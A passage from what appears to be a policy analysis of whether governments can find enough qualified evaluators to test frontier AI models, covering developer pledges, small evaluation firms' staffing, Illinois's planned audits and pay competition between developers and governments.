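In the short run, the developers' pledges will probably make evaluators scarcer. An embedded evaluator has to understand frontier models well enough to question the people who build them, and anyone who can do that today almost certainly has a job. If each of the two companies took five people, the total would equal a fifth of Irregular's staff, and a government would struggle to borrow those ten in the week before a release. Even if their employer stayed on the government's list, the list would overstate how many teams were free,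 and an official might be right to say that only one firm was available.

Some of these people are already spread thin, as Arcadia Impact's small team shows. One of its engineers was going to split his time between the library and contract work for Anthropic. Its new technical lead had come from the UK AI Security Institute, so the government had lost expertise to its own supplier.

The same team is also evidence that people can enter the field quickly. Its main senior engineer, who had 20 years of experience in ordinary software, joined as a volunteer in July 2024 and was working under contract by the following January. Others came from Facebook, the web company GoDaddy and an Australian bank. Maintaining a library is easier than testing an unreleased model for sabotage, so the hardest work would probably take more than six months to learn. Training a virologist takes far longer than that,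 though a working virologist could learn to write test questions in much less time.

Illinois's audits are more likely than the pledges to bring in new firms. Because a law requires the audits from a known date, a consultancy can hire and train people in 2027 with some confidence that it will have clients. How much this helps governments depends on what the audits involve. If an auditor mainly checks whether a developer followed its own safety plan, the work will attract accountants and compliance specialists, who won't be able to run a cyber evaluation. If auditors have to repeat some of the developer's tests, they will need the skills governments want, and there could be several more qualified evaluators by 2029.

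Developers can also outbid a government. The institute's bounty paid £100 to £200 an hour, and only for tests it accepted, while a developer with an audit to pass may pay more and pay regardless of the result. A government that wants priority access to a team during a release will have to pay in advance for an on-call contract, including for weeks when nothing needs testing. The best time to hold a competition for such a contract is before 2028, while several of the likely bidders still have time to write a bid.
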